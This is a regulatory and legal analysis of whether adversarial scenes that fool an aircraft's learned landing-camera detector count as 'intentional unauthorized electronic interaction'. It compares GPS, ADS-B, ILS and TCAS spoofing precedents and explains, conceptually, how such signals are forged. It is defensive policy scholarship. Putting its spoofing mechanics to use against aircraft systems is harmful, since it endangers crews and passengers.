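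The rest of the ASTM practice, however, strongly suggests that the committee was thinking of connected computers. The maker first asks whether the system connects to an external network or device. ASTM defines connectivity as the capacity to link "platforms, systems, and applications", and its examples are Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, USB ports, memory cards and loadable databases. A maker who finds no connection need only write a short statement, such as that "no information is transmitted (TX) to the aeroplane systems". If whatever a sensor picks up counted as transmitted information, no maker could truthfully write that about a system with an outside-air thermometer.

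The consequence would not be absurd, however, because the practice allows a maker to stop after a preliminary assessment if the worst outcome is no more than major. The thermometer would therefore probably require only some paperwork. The list of examples is also explicitly incomplete. Still, the scoring method in the practice's appendix includes only three kinds of technical protection (cryptography, authentication and authorization), and none of them can establish whether a runway is real. The definitions allow a lens to be treated as an interface, but the procedure seems to have been written without that idea in mind.

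Practitioners tend to read the term the same way. In *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process*, Blecken, Hintze and God write that aircraft makers are exposed to IUEI because the links between aircraft systems and outside entities allow access. They were explaining why the rules exist, though, and did not consider cameras.

The remaining premise depends on the phrase "forged data", which normally means data that misrepresents its source, such as a false message from a ground transmitter that appears to come from air traffic control. The image of the cloth, however, did come from the aircraft's camera, and it shows what was there.

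One objection is that if a scanner accurately copies a forged contract, most people would say that forged information has entered the system. The comparison works because a contract carries meaning before anyone scans it. Runway markings do too, since their shapes follow published conventions so that pilots can read them. A painted copy of those markings is false in much the same way as a forged contract. An odd texture that happens to push the detector's score over the threshold is harder to describe as forged, because it means nothing to anyone. If "forged data" covers changes to the physical scene at all, it may therefore include a convincing fake runway but exclude a pattern that no pilot would mistake for one. That distinction would be strange for a learned detector, since it can fail on either.

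### The case that they do not count

Access is only one of the seven items on the list, which also includes use, disruption and modification, so opponents cannot settle the matter by pointing out, correctly, that nobody has accessed anything. Martini also uses "access" loosely when explaining how to judge the difficulty of an attack, to mean having a window of opportunity and being able to interact with the system. Someone under the approach path has both. However, his outline of a typical attack includes a "breach" stage between delivery and effect, in which the attacker gains some form of unauthorized access, and the attack with the cloth has no such stage.

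A better objection is that the sensor has worked correctly. Xiao and colleagues describe a sensor's integrity as its measurement correctly reflecting the physical quantity it was designed to measure, and by that standard the landing camera's integrity is intact. The reply is that the standards protect the aircraft's safety, which depends on the runway position that reaches the autopilot. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* asks makers to assess the "information systems" of their products. If the camera and the detector form one such system, its output is wrong even though the camera worked correctly. But makers are asked to assess those systems against IUEI, so this shows only that the detector can be a target and leaves open whether the cloth counts as IUEI.

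Opponents can also say that a scene contains no data until something measures it, so the cloth holds no data until the camera records it. Fu and Xu made the related point in Communications of the ACM that software works on binary numbers representing a physical quantity, never on the quantity itself. But a radio message is also only a varying field until a receiver measures it, and "forged data" surely includes forged radio messages. The radio message differs from the cloth in that its sender encoded it for a receiver to decode. The objection is sounder if it rests on encoding rather than measurement, though fake runway markings then become a borderline case again.

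The word "electronic" is the biggest obstacle to the broad reading. A glossary published by EASA describes IUEI as deliberately engaging in "electronic activities or communications" without proper authorisation. Its examples include access to computer systems, networks or data. This wording concerns what the attacker does and the channel used, and spreading cloth is not an electronic activity. Operating a projector or a laser might be, so the glossary's description could cover attacks that aim energy at a sensor but not those that alter the objects it senses. The ASISP Working Group's explanation that "electronic" means digital would exclude both.

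Every electronic sensor turns what it detects into an electrical signal. A defender of the broad reading can argue that light entering a camera becomes an electronic interaction when the sensor turns it into electric charge. But then warming a thermocouple with a hairdryer would also be an electronic interaction, and the word "electronic" would no longer exclude anything a sensor can detect. The committees presumably kept the word in the term because they wanted it to exclude something.

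### Who authorises light?

Most computer systems have someone who decides who may use them, but nobody decides which light may fall on a camera. Its maker built it to accept whatever light reaches it, including sunlight, headlamps and reflections from snow. An attacker's light and sunlight are therefore both authorized if that design counts as permission, and both unauthorized if permission must come from a person.

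The law does not settle this either. A farmer may be entitled to spread white cloth on his own land, but one of Martini's slides reads "unauthorized ≠ unlawful", and the working group tied permission to what the system's definition or function allows. That test can be applied to the attacker's use of the light rather than to the light itself. The camera's function is to find real runways, so using light to lead it to a false one falls outside that function.

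American courts have faced similar questions about computer crime, and their answers are a useful analogy, though they have no authority over aircraft certification. In *Cybercrime's Scope*, Kerr (2003) examined what it means to "access" a computer "without authorization" and distinguished two views of access. In the virtual view, a computer is like a building, and a person accesses it by getting inside. In the physical view, it is a machine, and a person accesses it by sending it something it processes. Someone who opens a log-in page and goes no further has accessed the computer in the physical sense but not in the virtual one.

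Courts have reached opposite conclusions on nearly identical facts, under statutes that defined access in almost the same words. In *State v. Allen*, the Kansas Supreme Court held that a man who had dialled a telephone company's computers had not accessed them, because there was no proof that he got past the password prompt. In *State v. Riley*, the Washington Supreme Court held that dialling in and guessing at codes was access.

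The same distinction applies to the landing camera. In the virtual view, neither the projector nor the cloth gets anyone inside the aircraft's systems. In the physical view, the projector plausibly does, because its operator sends light to the camera and the computer processes it. The cloth is less clear even in the physical view, because Kerr's examples all involve someone sending a communication to a machine, and the person in the field only leaves the cloth within the camera's view.

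The closest case on authorization is *United States v. Morris*, about a student whose self-copying program shut down much of the early internet. The appeals court found his access unauthorized because he exploited weaknesses in programs instead of using the programs for their intended function. Kerr traced this test to the shared expectations of computer users. The test resembles the working group's and would probably make the white pattern unauthorized.

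Kerr also described how such reasoning can become circular. Courts tended to assume that an owner would not want a harmful use, had therefore implicitly forbidden it, and so had not authorized it. The same reasoning would make any intentional and dangerous light aimed at an aircraft unauthorized by definition, and "unauthorized" would add nothing to "intentional". A loose reading can send someone to prison in criminal law, and Kerr noted that courts read these statutes more broadly in civil disputes for much the same reason. The problem matters less in certification too, but a manufacturer still needs to know where its duty ends.

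*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) considers whether changing what a sensor sees can count as hacking. In its example, the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars will read them as speed limit signs. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. The founder arguably caused the sign to transmit information to the car. But the paper also finds it a stretch to treat small changes in the visible world as a transmission, and notes that the founder had not bypassed any security measure. It concludes that whether the Act applies is unclear.

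The cases that Calo and colleagues collected do not resolve the question. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court accepted a radio signal that jammed police communications as a transmission under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Calo and colleagues thought the danger to the public had encouraged this generous reading. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler had found that pressing the buttons of an electronic poker machine in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court declined to apply the act because he had not circumvented anything. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) likewise attributed the legal uncertainty facing researchers who attack machine learning systems to a split in how the act is interpreted.

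*Kane* and *Morris* support opposite conclusions about the landing camera. Like the gambler in *Kane*, the person with the cloth gives the machine an input of the kind it was built to accept. But that person also exploits a weakness, as Morris did, to get a result the designers never intended. The working group's explanation is closer to *Morris*, so the word "unauthorized" probably would not exclude the pattern from the aviation definition. The word "electronic" is more likely to exclude it.

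## What the exclusions for physical attack and electromagnetic disturbance remove

The word "electronic" may already keep the white pattern out of the definition. A manufacturer who wants a narrow duty can also rely on the exclusions, because every version since 2014 excludes physical attacks and some form of electromagnetic interference. The exclusions can only narrow the definition, so an attack that falls under neither must still be an unauthorized electronic interaction before the manufacturer has to deal with it.

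### What counts as a physical attack

The public texts do not define "physical attack", but regulators and their advisers have given examples of what they leave to others. The ASISP Working Group did not address people who "could gain physical access to aircraft to cause malicious damage". It listed improper maintenance, fuel contamination and cutting wire bundles, and left them to the FAA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Transportation Security Administration. The FAA repeated the passage almost word for word in a footnote to its 2024 proposal.

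In each example, someone gains access to the aircraft, or to something that goes into it, and leaves the aircraft damaged or unfit to fly. The person who spreads cloth in a field gains access to neither. If the crew notices the error and goes around, the aircraft is in the same condition as before.

Practitioners seem to have similar examples in mind. Lomas (2025), in *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a*, describes a physical attack as "taking a hammer to an LRU" (a line-replaceable unit, which is a box of electronics that mechanics can swap quickly) and equates IUEI with hacking. The white pattern involves neither a hammer blow nor hacking in the usual sense, so his account leaves it unclassified.

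An attack can be physical without the attacker touching the aircraft, though. Firing a shoulder-fired missile from kilometres away is plainly a physical attack. EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety* (2024), a study that three companies carried out for the agency, includes a closer example. It compares the design rules for large airplanes with a list of 36 security threats, one of which is an insider who deliberately leaves debris where an engine may suck it in. The study classes this as sabotage. Like the pattern, the debris is left on the ground for an aircraft to come across. But debris and missiles do harm by breaking something, whereas the pattern works only if the aircraft's equipment is intact and processes what it detects.

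Plugging an infected USB device into an aircraft system is a physical act, but the working group counted the result as IUEI because the harm came about through malware. A manufacturer would therefore need more than the fact that spreading cloth is a physical act to show that using it against an aircraft is a physical attack. The pattern does its harm through a false runway position, which is not physical damage, although it is not malware either.

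RTCA's 2018 methods standard calls the safety aspects of physical attacks "Aviation Security" and refers readers to Annex 17 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Annex 17 requires governments to prevent "acts of unlawful interference", mostly through measures such as screening, access control and patrols. Its list of such acts includes communicating false information that endangers an aircraft, so a government might well treat the pattern as unlawful interference. But Annex 17 places duties on governments and does not require a manufacturer to build a detector that is hard to fool.

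The 2014 edition of the same standard was a little more specific. Its scope section, as reprinted by GlobalSpec, excluded physical attacks "on the aircraft (or ground element)" and, separately, airport security. "Ground element" probably means ground equipment that works with the aircraft's systems. A painted panel beside the runway, inside the airport fence, could fall under airport security. It is harder to say the same of cloth in a farmer's field outside the fence. Yet both affect the camera in the same way, so it would be odd if the maker's duty depended on which side of the fence the object was on.

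Overall, the examples favour a narrow sense of "physical attack", in which someone damages the aircraft by gaining physical access to it or by hitting it with something. The pattern does not fit that sense. The main evidence against the narrow reading is the FAA footnote that gives jamming as an example of a physical attack.

### What the radiated-field rules test

Safety rules already address electromagnetic disturbance. Radars and broadcast transmitters can induce currents in an aircraft's wiring strong enough to disrupt its electronics. Section 25.1317 of both the American and European rules for large airplanes therefore requires protection from high-intensity radiated fields (HIRF).

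The rules specify how strong a field the aircraft must withstand at each radio frequency from 10 kHz to 40 GHz. The highest value is a peak of 3,000 volts per metre. To convert a field strength E into power per square metre, engineers square it and divide by 377 ohms, the impedance of free space:

S = E² / 377 = 3,000² / 377 ≈ 24,000 watts per square metre

This is about 24 times the power of full sunlight. A function whose failure would prevent continued safe flight and landing must keep working during and after exposure to the specified fields. Less critical systems have to pass easier tests.

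Manufacturers measure or calculate how much energy reaches the wiring and test individual pieces of equipment on the ground. RTCA's DO-160, the general environmental test standard for airborne equipment, describes these tests. Engineers put the equipment in a shielded room, aim an antenna at it or drive current into its cables, and step through the frequencies while checking that the equipment still meets its specification. They use simple test signals, such as a steady tone, a tone that switches on and off a thousand times a second, and short pulses.

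An instrument can fail a HIRF test by showing a wrong value, so the HIRF rules cover some false readings. But the test reveals only those that a standard signal happens to cause. Testers do not search for the one signal that would make an instrument report a believable wrong height, or show the camera a picture of a runway. The tests look for upset or damage from energy, so field strength matters most. A deceptive signal depends on its pattern, and at dusk a projector could shine a runway outline into a lens with a tiny fraction of the power used in these tests.

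The HIRF range also stops far below the frequencies of light. Green light has a frequency of about 540,000 GHz, more than 13,000 times the upper limit. Heat-sensing cameras detect infrared at roughly 30,000 GHz, 750 times the limit.

The Ministero della Difesa has tried to bring deliberate interference and HIRF together in *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (2020), a directive on certifying Italian military aircraft. The directive quotes an IUEI definition that excludes jamming, then adds "intentional electromagnetic interference" as another cyber threat. It defines this as the malicious generation of electromagnetic energy that introduces "noise or signals" into electronic systems and so disrupts, confuses or damages them. The words "signals" and "confuses" seem broad enough to include deception.

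In practice, however, the directive treats such interference as a particular type of HIRF and assumes that the HIRF test values are sufficient unless intelligence services or the development contract specify a new waveform. According to the directive, an electromagnetic signal can change a processor's clock frequency or the value of a variable in a running program, but this is more feasible in a laboratory than against an aircraft in flight because of the precision and power required.

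That judgement is sensible for attacks that force energy into a computer designed to keep it out. It does not apply to a camera, whose lens collects outside light and focuses it on the sensor. An attacker who uses the lens needs far less power and does not need to know how the wiring runs.

### When the disturbance is light

Light and radio are both electromagnetic waves, so the exclusion for electromagnetic disturbance is awkward to apply to cameras. If the term means any unwanted electromagnetic influence, no optical deception would count as IUEI, however dangerous. The exclusion would remove the projector, the laser and the white pattern, which works by reflecting more sunlight towards the lens than grass would.

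Engineering usage somewhat supports this broad reading. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard vocabulary defines an electromagnetic disturbance as any electromagnetic phenomenon that may degrade the performance of equipment, and it mentions unwanted signals as well as noise. But a manufacturer relying on this reading would have to explain how the pattern degrades the camera's performance when the camera records it accurately.

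The larger difficulty is that a malicious command sent over Wi-Fi is also an unwanted electromagnetic signal. Several of the routes on the FAA's list are radio links, so excluding everything an attacker sends by radio would exclude many of the attacks the rule is meant to cover. The results would also be arbitrary, since using a lamp to attack a camera would be excluded, but using a loudspeaker to attack a gyroscope would not, because sound is not electromagnetic.

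The exclusion makes more sense if "disturbance" means energy that carries no encoded message. The definition then still covers a Wi-Fi command or a forged radio message, which a receiver decodes as data, but not the projector's light. This reading fits the working group's explanation that "electronic" means digital. It is probably the closest to what the committees intended, though no public text confirms it.

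A still narrower reading would limit "disturbance" to energy that damages equipment or stops it from working. The exclusion would then cover a lamp that whites out the camera's picture, but not a projector that casts an image of a runway. EASA's *SIB 2022-02R4*, a safety bulletin on interference with satellite navigation, gives a reason for this distinction by describing the effects of jamming as typically immediate and noticeable.

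Learned detectors make it harder to distinguish losing a function from receiving false information. If someone dazzles a camera used to detect other aircraft rather than a runway, the detector may keep running and report that nothing is ahead. The attacker has only overwhelmed the sensor, but the autopilot receives a false "all clear". The distinction works only if the system can detect that its camera has been blinded.

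The table applies both exclusions to the four entry points from scene to decision. "Survives" means only that neither exclusion removes the attack.

| Entry point | Broad reading: any physical or electromagnetic means | Middle reading: objects, and energy that carries no message | Narrow reading: damage or loss of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: altered data inside the aircraft | survives | survives | survives |
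| B: forged radio message | removed | survives | survives |
| C: aimed light, sound or radio energy | removed | removed | survives if it causes a false reading, removed if it blinds or damages the sensor |
| D: altered object or surface in the scene | removed | removed | survives |

### What the security process is for

The wording rules out the broad reading but little else, so both sides have to argue from the purpose of the security process. Those who favour a wide duty can cite a sentence in RTCA's 2018 standard: "Existing safety processes have not had to consider intentional disruption." If the security process exists because the safety rules did not cover deliberate acts, narrow exclusions are better because they leave fewer deliberate acts that no manufacturer has to consider.

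They can also argue that each exclusion leaves its subject to another set of rules and should extend no further than those rules do. Physical attacks fall under aviation security, and radiated energy falls under the HIRF rules, at least according to the Italian directive. But the HIRF rules stop at 40 GHz, and Annex 17 does not set requirements for detectors, so neither exclusion should exclude optical deception. The argument is attractive, but it assumes that the committees excluded electromagnetic disturbance because the HIRF rules covered it, and the published scope sections do not give the committees' reason.

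Those who favour a narrow duty can say that regulators created the process for connected aircraft. EASA's *Aircraft cybersecurity* (2019), the proposal that led to the European rule, describes the threat as interference with "on-board electronic networks and systems". The FAA's proposal also focuses on connected systems, unauthorized access and malicious changes. The white pattern involves no access and changes nothing on board. John Connolly of Atkins objected at the time that the European proposal was too centred on information technology and should also address weaknesses in avionics-level operating technology. EASA noted the comment but made no change.

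The FAA's cost estimate also supports the narrow reading. The agency issued 68 special conditions on cybersecurity from 2013 through 2022. It expected the permanent rule to have no significant impact on applicants and to save the agency about $92,000 a year. A duty to look for every scene that could fool a camera would probably be expensive, so the FAA likely did not mean to create one. But the estimate assumes that the next ten years of projects will resemble the last ten, when makers of large airplanes were not generally asking regulators to approve learned detectors for landing.

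Manufacturers also worry about a duty with no clear limit. The European industry association ASD asked EASA to reword its proposal so that manufacturers would not have to demonstrate actions "beyond the scope of a relevant security perimeter", and EASA partially accepted the request. ASD was concerned about design tools and test benches, but its concern applies even more strongly to the world outside the airplane, because a manufacturer cannot examine every field under an approach path the way it can examine every connector on board.

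This objection is weaker than it looks, because makers do not control birds or ice either, yet they must show that an airplane can cope with specified bird strikes and icing conditions. Regulators could similarly limit a duty to handle deceptive scenes by agreeing on a set of test scenes, although an attacker could study the set and choose a scene outside it.

The documents better support the connected-aircraft account. RTCA's sentence explains why aviation needed a security process, but it does not imply that the process must cover every deliberate act. The middle reading is therefore the most likely in practice, and it excludes both the projector and the pattern.

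### Gaps between the security process and physical security

If the exclusions remove optical deception, it matters whether other security measures cover it. EASA's study found no general safety requirement that covers a failure of aviation security to protect the aircraft from physical threats. Designers assume that governments, airports and airlines will provide a secure environment. Nearly 80 percent of the people surveyed agreed that the aircraft should not be the "first line of defence", and over 90 percent thought that security measures belong primarily on the ground.

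The researchers had doubts about how secure that environment is. According to the study, European states comply with about 80 percent of the EU's aviation security rules. In 2017 the International Civil Aviation Organization set a goal for every state to implement more than 90 percent of Annex 17's framework. In 2024 it lowered the goal to 80 percent of states implementing 75 percent of the framework. The researchers could not confirm that designers and regulators were fully aware of this.

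Regulators have also made exceptions to the principle that physical security belongs on the ground. CS 25.795 requires makers of large airplanes to provide a secure cockpit door, a place where a bomb would do the least harm, and enough separation between systems for some to survive an explosion. Aircraft designers must therefore still account for some physical attacks, even though IUEI excludes them. But these requirements concern intruders, explosives, smoke and similar dangers, and none would make a detector harder to fool.

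The study concluded that the design specifications had no substantial gaps, although 29 to 55 percent of respondents saw major gaps in the protection against each of three kinds of threat, including IUEI. It placed the weaknesses mostly outside the design rules, for example in the security of software updates stored temporarily before being loaded onto an aircraft.

This conclusion is weak evidence about sensor deception because the study's threat analysis barely covers it. The analysis considers two forms of IUEI, in which an attacker either makes a critical function unavailable or tampers with its data. Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation appear only as factors that could worsen the threat from drones. The study lists the HIRF rule among requirements indirectly related to security but does not match it to any threat.

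The original list of 36 threats included a laser attack during flight, but the researchers left it out of the final analysis, which covered only threats that aircraft design might mitigate. They had linked lasers to air traffic services and flight operations, not to aircraft equipment. That makes sense for a laser that dazzles a pilot, but a laser aimed at a camera that guides the autopilot would affect aircraft equipment directly.

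## How forged navigation and surveillance signals have been treated

A forged radio message is the only attack from outside the aircraft that still meets the definition under the middle reading of the exclusions. It is also the closest precedent for spoofing the landing camera, since in both cases the attacker stays on the ground, never logs in to anything, and makes working equipment report something false. Airliners now routinely receive forged satellite navigation signals, so regulators have had to decide how to classify the problem and who should deal with it.

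### Why these signals can be imitated

GPS and similar systems work by timing. Each satellite broadcasts its own position along with a repeating code, and the receiver works out how long the code took to arrive. Multiplying that time by the speed of light, c, gives a distance. The receiver's clock is slightly wrong, so the measured distance to satellite number i is

ρᵢ = |qᵢ − p| + c·b

where qᵢ is the satellite's position, p is the receiver's position and b is the clock error. The position has three coordinates, which makes four unknowns with b, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

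To move the computed position by a displacement d, an attacker has to change each measured distance by about −uᵢ·d, where uᵢ is the unit vector from the receiver to the satellite. For example, to make an aircraft appear 1 km north of its true position, the attacker must make a satellite due north and 30 degrees above the horizon seem 866 metres nearer, so its code has to arrive 2.9 microseconds early. A satellite due south at the same elevation must seem 866 metres farther away, and one directly overhead needs no change. If the attacker shifts every code by the same amount, only the clock error b changes, so the position is still right but the receiver supplies the wrong time to other systems.

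Nothing in the ordinary civil GPS signal proves that it came from a satellite. The codes are public, and the genuine signals are so weak when they reach the aircraft that a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. An attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them elsewhere, without changing their data, can make other receivers compute the position of the recording antenna.

Aircraft also announce their own positions by radio, using ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast). Each message carries a 24-bit aircraft address but no signature, so the message alone does not show whether a real aircraft sent it. The International Civil Aviation Organization pointed this out in 2011 and, according to the ASISP Working Group, advised that building a transmitter took neither exceptional expertise nor very expensive hardware, and that sending false traffic from the ground was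 feasible.

TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, sends radio queries to transponders on nearby aircraft and times their replies. Every transponder waits a fixed time before replying, so the rest of the delay gives the distance. A device that replies one microsecond too soon appears 150 metres closer than it is. An attacker therefore needs fast equipment but no secret information.

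The instrument landing system is older and simpler. For sideways guidance, a transmitter near the runway sends overlapping beams, one with a 90 Hz tone and the other with a 150 Hz tone. The tones are equally strong on the centreline, and a different one is stronger on each side. The receiver compares the two. A second transmitter provides vertical guidance in the same way. The guidance depends only on the balance between the tones and includes no digital message, so an attacker can falsify it by sending a stronger pair of tones or by adding a little of one.

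### Spoofing of airliners in 2025 and 2026

No one has a reliable count of how often spoofing happens. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of an Aviation Week article, gives EASA's figure of about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also cites a belief that the true number is 50 times higher, which would be about 300,000. According to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*, GPS spoofing reports to the International Air Transport Association (IATA) rose 193 percent from 2023 to 2025, while reports of jamming rose 67 percent. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors had experienced suspected spoofing by March 2026.

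Aircraft recordings give firmer numbers for a slightly different problem, loss of the GPS signal. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) counted these losses across about 30.7 million flights. The rate rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. This count could miss the most successful spoofing attacks, because a spoofed receiver may keep reporting a position. IATA was still developing a separate measure of spoofing in February 2026.

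A false position affects more than the navigation display. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, so it may give a false "pull up" warning or fail to give a necessary one. Text messages between pilots and controllers depend on GPS time and can also fail. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover, long enough for an aircraft to fly far from where the fault began.

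A spoofed airliner may also broadcast a false position to everyone around it, because ADS-B takes the aircraft's position from GPS. The ADS-B message itself is genuine, since it comes from the right aircraft and accurately repeats what the receiver computed. The landing camera's picture of the white pattern is similarly accurate, but it involves no forged signal, whereas the airliner's error began with a forged GPS signal.

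Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, written for EASA's online community, stresses that the aircraft remains fully controllable. However, crews may not know at first whether they have a technical fault, a problem affecting only their own aircraft, or interference across the whole area. They then have to cross-check several sources while flying and talking to controllers. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* reports that spoofing around Dallas in 2022 delayed more than 230 departures, and that pilots had to fall back on ground-based navigation aids and radar guidance.

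### Experiments on forged landing and collision signals

Ground-based aids can also be spoofed. In *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems* (2019), Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues at Northeastern University used inexpensive programmable radios to forge landing beams. They first showed on aviation receivers that they could control the needle that shows a pilot how far the aircraft is from the centreline. They tried both methods described above. Overpowering the genuine signal with a complete counterfeit is simpler, but adding a single tone to unbalance the genuine signal needs less power.

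A fixed false signal would look wrong as the aircraft moved, because the needle would not respond properly to the pilot's corrections. The team therefore built a transmitter that tracked the aircraft's position and continuously adjusted the signal to match. They tested the attack in a flight simulator with the autopilot flying the approach. The aircraft touched down between 18 and more than 50 metres from where it should have. Many large runways are 45 metres wide, so an error of 50 metres to the side would put the aircraft off the runway.

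The simulated autopilot followed the needle alone, whereas a crew in clear weather could also look out of the window. *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) examined how pilots respond to attacks by putting 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 in a simulator and attacking the collision-avoidance, ground-proximity warning and landing systems. The attacks led to abandoned approaches, avoidance manoeuvres and diversions. In 38 percent of cases the pilots switched off the system under attack, so the attacker had in effect disabled a safety system without damaging it. Switching it off was a reasonable way to stop false alarms, but it also removed the protection against a real collision with another aircraft or the ground.

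### How the working group divided the responsibility

A forged navigation message seems to fit easily within the 2018 definition, which names "forged data". The intent requirement should be met even when the spoofer has no interest in airliners, because the working group's explanation says the deliberate act need not be aimed at aviation. This matters because IATA identifies military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference affecting civil aviation, and much of it occurs near conflict zones, where airliners may be bystanders.

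The group nevertheless did not expect each aircraft maker to solve the problem. The FAA had asked the group whether equipment that communicates with air traffic services needed its own security assessment. Regulators already set minimum standards for such equipment, and the FAA publishes its standards as Technical Standard Orders. A GPS receiver approved to one of these standards can go into many types of aircraft.

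The ASISP Working Group said that manufacturers were not expected to deal with the security of communication, navigation and surveillance systems "on an ad hoc basis for each certification". It said the committees that write the equipment standards should add security requirements when they revise them. The group's Recommendation 27 asked the FAA to review the existing standards with industry and decide where specific protections would help.

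RTCA had already begun this work for satellite navigation. In March 2015 it agreed, at the FAA's request, that new receiver standards should address "to the extent practicable, the threats of intentional interference and spoofing". Three months later the FAA proposed a general instruction on "cybersecurity", which industry rejected as too broad. Industry was willing to accept spoofing as a design problem for receivers, but only as one named threat with a definite limit.

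This does not mean the group classified spoofing as an IUEI. In the same pages, it recommended the same treatment for jamming, even though the definition it was using excluded jamming. It also said its main task concerned connections to networks that governments do not run. GPS and air traffic services are mostly government services, so the group may have set them apart because of who operates them, regardless of the type of attack.

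In one of its research recommendations, the group asked the FAA to study ways of detecting vulnerabilities "in receiving transponder and ADS-B Data in aircraft". This places at least part of the weakness in how the aircraft handles incoming radio data, not only in the broadcast system as a whole. But the recommendation did not require anything of applicants.

The protections the group described for ADS-B were mostly on the ground. One compares a signal's arrival times at several stations. A signal from an aircraft 30 km from one station and 60 km from another should reach the second station 100 microseconds later. A forger's signal sent from halfway between the stations would reach both at the same time, so the false position would fail the check. Controllers can also compare the broadcast with radar. Another aircraft that receives the false message directly cannot use either check in the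 same form.

Progress on authentication has been slower. The group described plans for digital signatures on text messages between pilots and controllers, with technical work due to finish in 2016. Ten years later, GAO still found weaknesses in the authentication, encryption and design of the text applications it examined.

### EASA's answers and the FAA's list

EASA's draft of AMC 20-42 mentioned the certification of services such as air traffic management and data links. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) objected that this "likely would cause confusion" about what an applicant must do. It pointed to the separate work on communication links, GPS and ADS-B, and noted that manufacturers must follow the equipment standards and may not make changes that stop systems from working together. For example, a manufacturer that added its own signature to ADS-B messages might produce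 messages that nobody else could read.

EASA marked the comment "Accepted". GAMA had asked EASA only to delete the example, so the acceptance does not settle whether a forged GPS signal is an IUEI. It does suggest that EASA was content to leave the design of these shared systems to the people who write their standards.

EASA said slightly more in reply to the European Cockpit Association and Lufthansa. Both wanted the security assessment to cover systems connected to the product, because a change in one system can create risks in another. EASA agreed in principle but refused to change the text. It said that the applicant must first define a "security environment", which includes connected systems that the manufacturer does not control, and gave "signal in space" as its example. In navigation, this phrase means the signal travelling from the transmitter to the receiver.

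The reply can support either side, but the method fits better with the view that makers have to consider false signals. Applicants describe the security environment to identify threats from outside, so placing the signal there is no reason to ignore what a false one could do on board. Makers also have to consider attacks from the internet, which they do not control either. Under the other interpretation, a maker can say that protecting a signal in the environment is somebody else's job.

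Leaving everything to equipment standards would also create a practical problem. The European industry association ASD suggested designing standard equipment around the severity of the threat conditions it might face. EASA rejected this, replying that the threat condition is hard to know before the equipment is installed. The supplier of a GPS receiver may not know whether its output will go to a map display or to the terrain warning system. IATA notes that the effects of interference depend partly on how the aircraft manufacturer has integrated the receiver. Only the manufacturer can see the whole path from the receiver to the systems that use its output, even if the receiver's supplier is better placed to detect a false signal.

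The FAA's 2024 proposal gives the strongest official support for treating forged navigation messages as IUEI. It lists "GPS and satellite-based augmentation system digital data" among the places where weaknesses may enter. An augmentation system broadcasts corrections that make GPS more accurate and warns receivers about faulty satellites.

Still, the entry names only a route for an attack. Someone could exploit a software bug through GPS data, for example by sending a malformed message that crashes the receiver. That would be a conventional cyberattack, unlike sending well-formed signals that produce a false position. The words "digital data" also fit the corrections better than the timing of the codes, although changing the timing alone is enough to move the computed position. The FAA probably meant to include spoofing, since it was well known by 2024, but the proposal does not explicitly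 include it.

### Collision avoidance as a software-style vulnerability

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, describing two weaknesses. An attacker with suitable radios could make nonexistent aircraft appear on a crew's display and possibly trigger instructions to climb or descend. With some older transponders, an attacker could also pose as a ground station and send a command to turn those instructions off.

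CISA gave each weakness an entry in the public catalogue used for software flaws. It classed the false aircraft as reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision, and the false command as external control of a system setting. It judged that both attacks worked in a laboratory but were unlikely elsewhere because they needed very specific conditions. Operators could prevent the false command by fitting a newer transponder or collision-avoidance system. CISA knew of no fix for the false aircraft.

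In 2016 the working group listed TCAS among the existing protections against GPS spoofing because TCAS measures distance independently. The advisory undermines that reasoning. TCAS is still useful when an attacker forges only GPS, but an independent source is a weaker check if the same attacker can forge it too. The landing-system experiment raises the same doubt about the conventional approaches that IATA recommends when GPS is unreliable.

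The advisory is a limited precedent for the definition because CISA does not certify aircraft and its catalogue has no rule corresponding to the IUEI exclusions. "Untrusted inputs" describes the light entering a landing camera as well as it describes a radio reply, so the label cannot be used to determine where IUEI ends. GAO uses terms even more loosely, calling jamming a cyberattack. The advisory is more useful for CISA's finding that the weakness is in the TCAS II standard itself. Equipment can follow its specification exactly and still have a security vulnerability, which weakens the argument that an attack does not count because the sensor worked as designed.

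### From radio messages to light and objects

The precedent supports treating a forged radio message (entry point B) as an IUEI while leaving much of the remedy to common equipment standards. This is consistent because the definition only determines which threats count, so the equipment standards can determine who should build the protection. An aircraft maker would still have to consider what happens when a false but correctly formatted message reaches its systems.

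Whether the precedent extends to aimed energy (C) and altered objects (D) depends on which feature of these attacks matters under the definition. The table groups several examples by two features that might matter.

| Attack | Does it use a false digital message? | Does the attacker transmit anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented aircraft on ADS-B | yes | yes |
| Rebroadcast of genuine GPS signals | no, the data is genuine but arrives late | yes |
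| Forged landing beam | no, the guidance is a balance of tones | yes |
| Runway image projected into a camera | no | yes |
| Vehicle parked where it distorts a landing beam | no | no |
| White pattern in a field | no | no |

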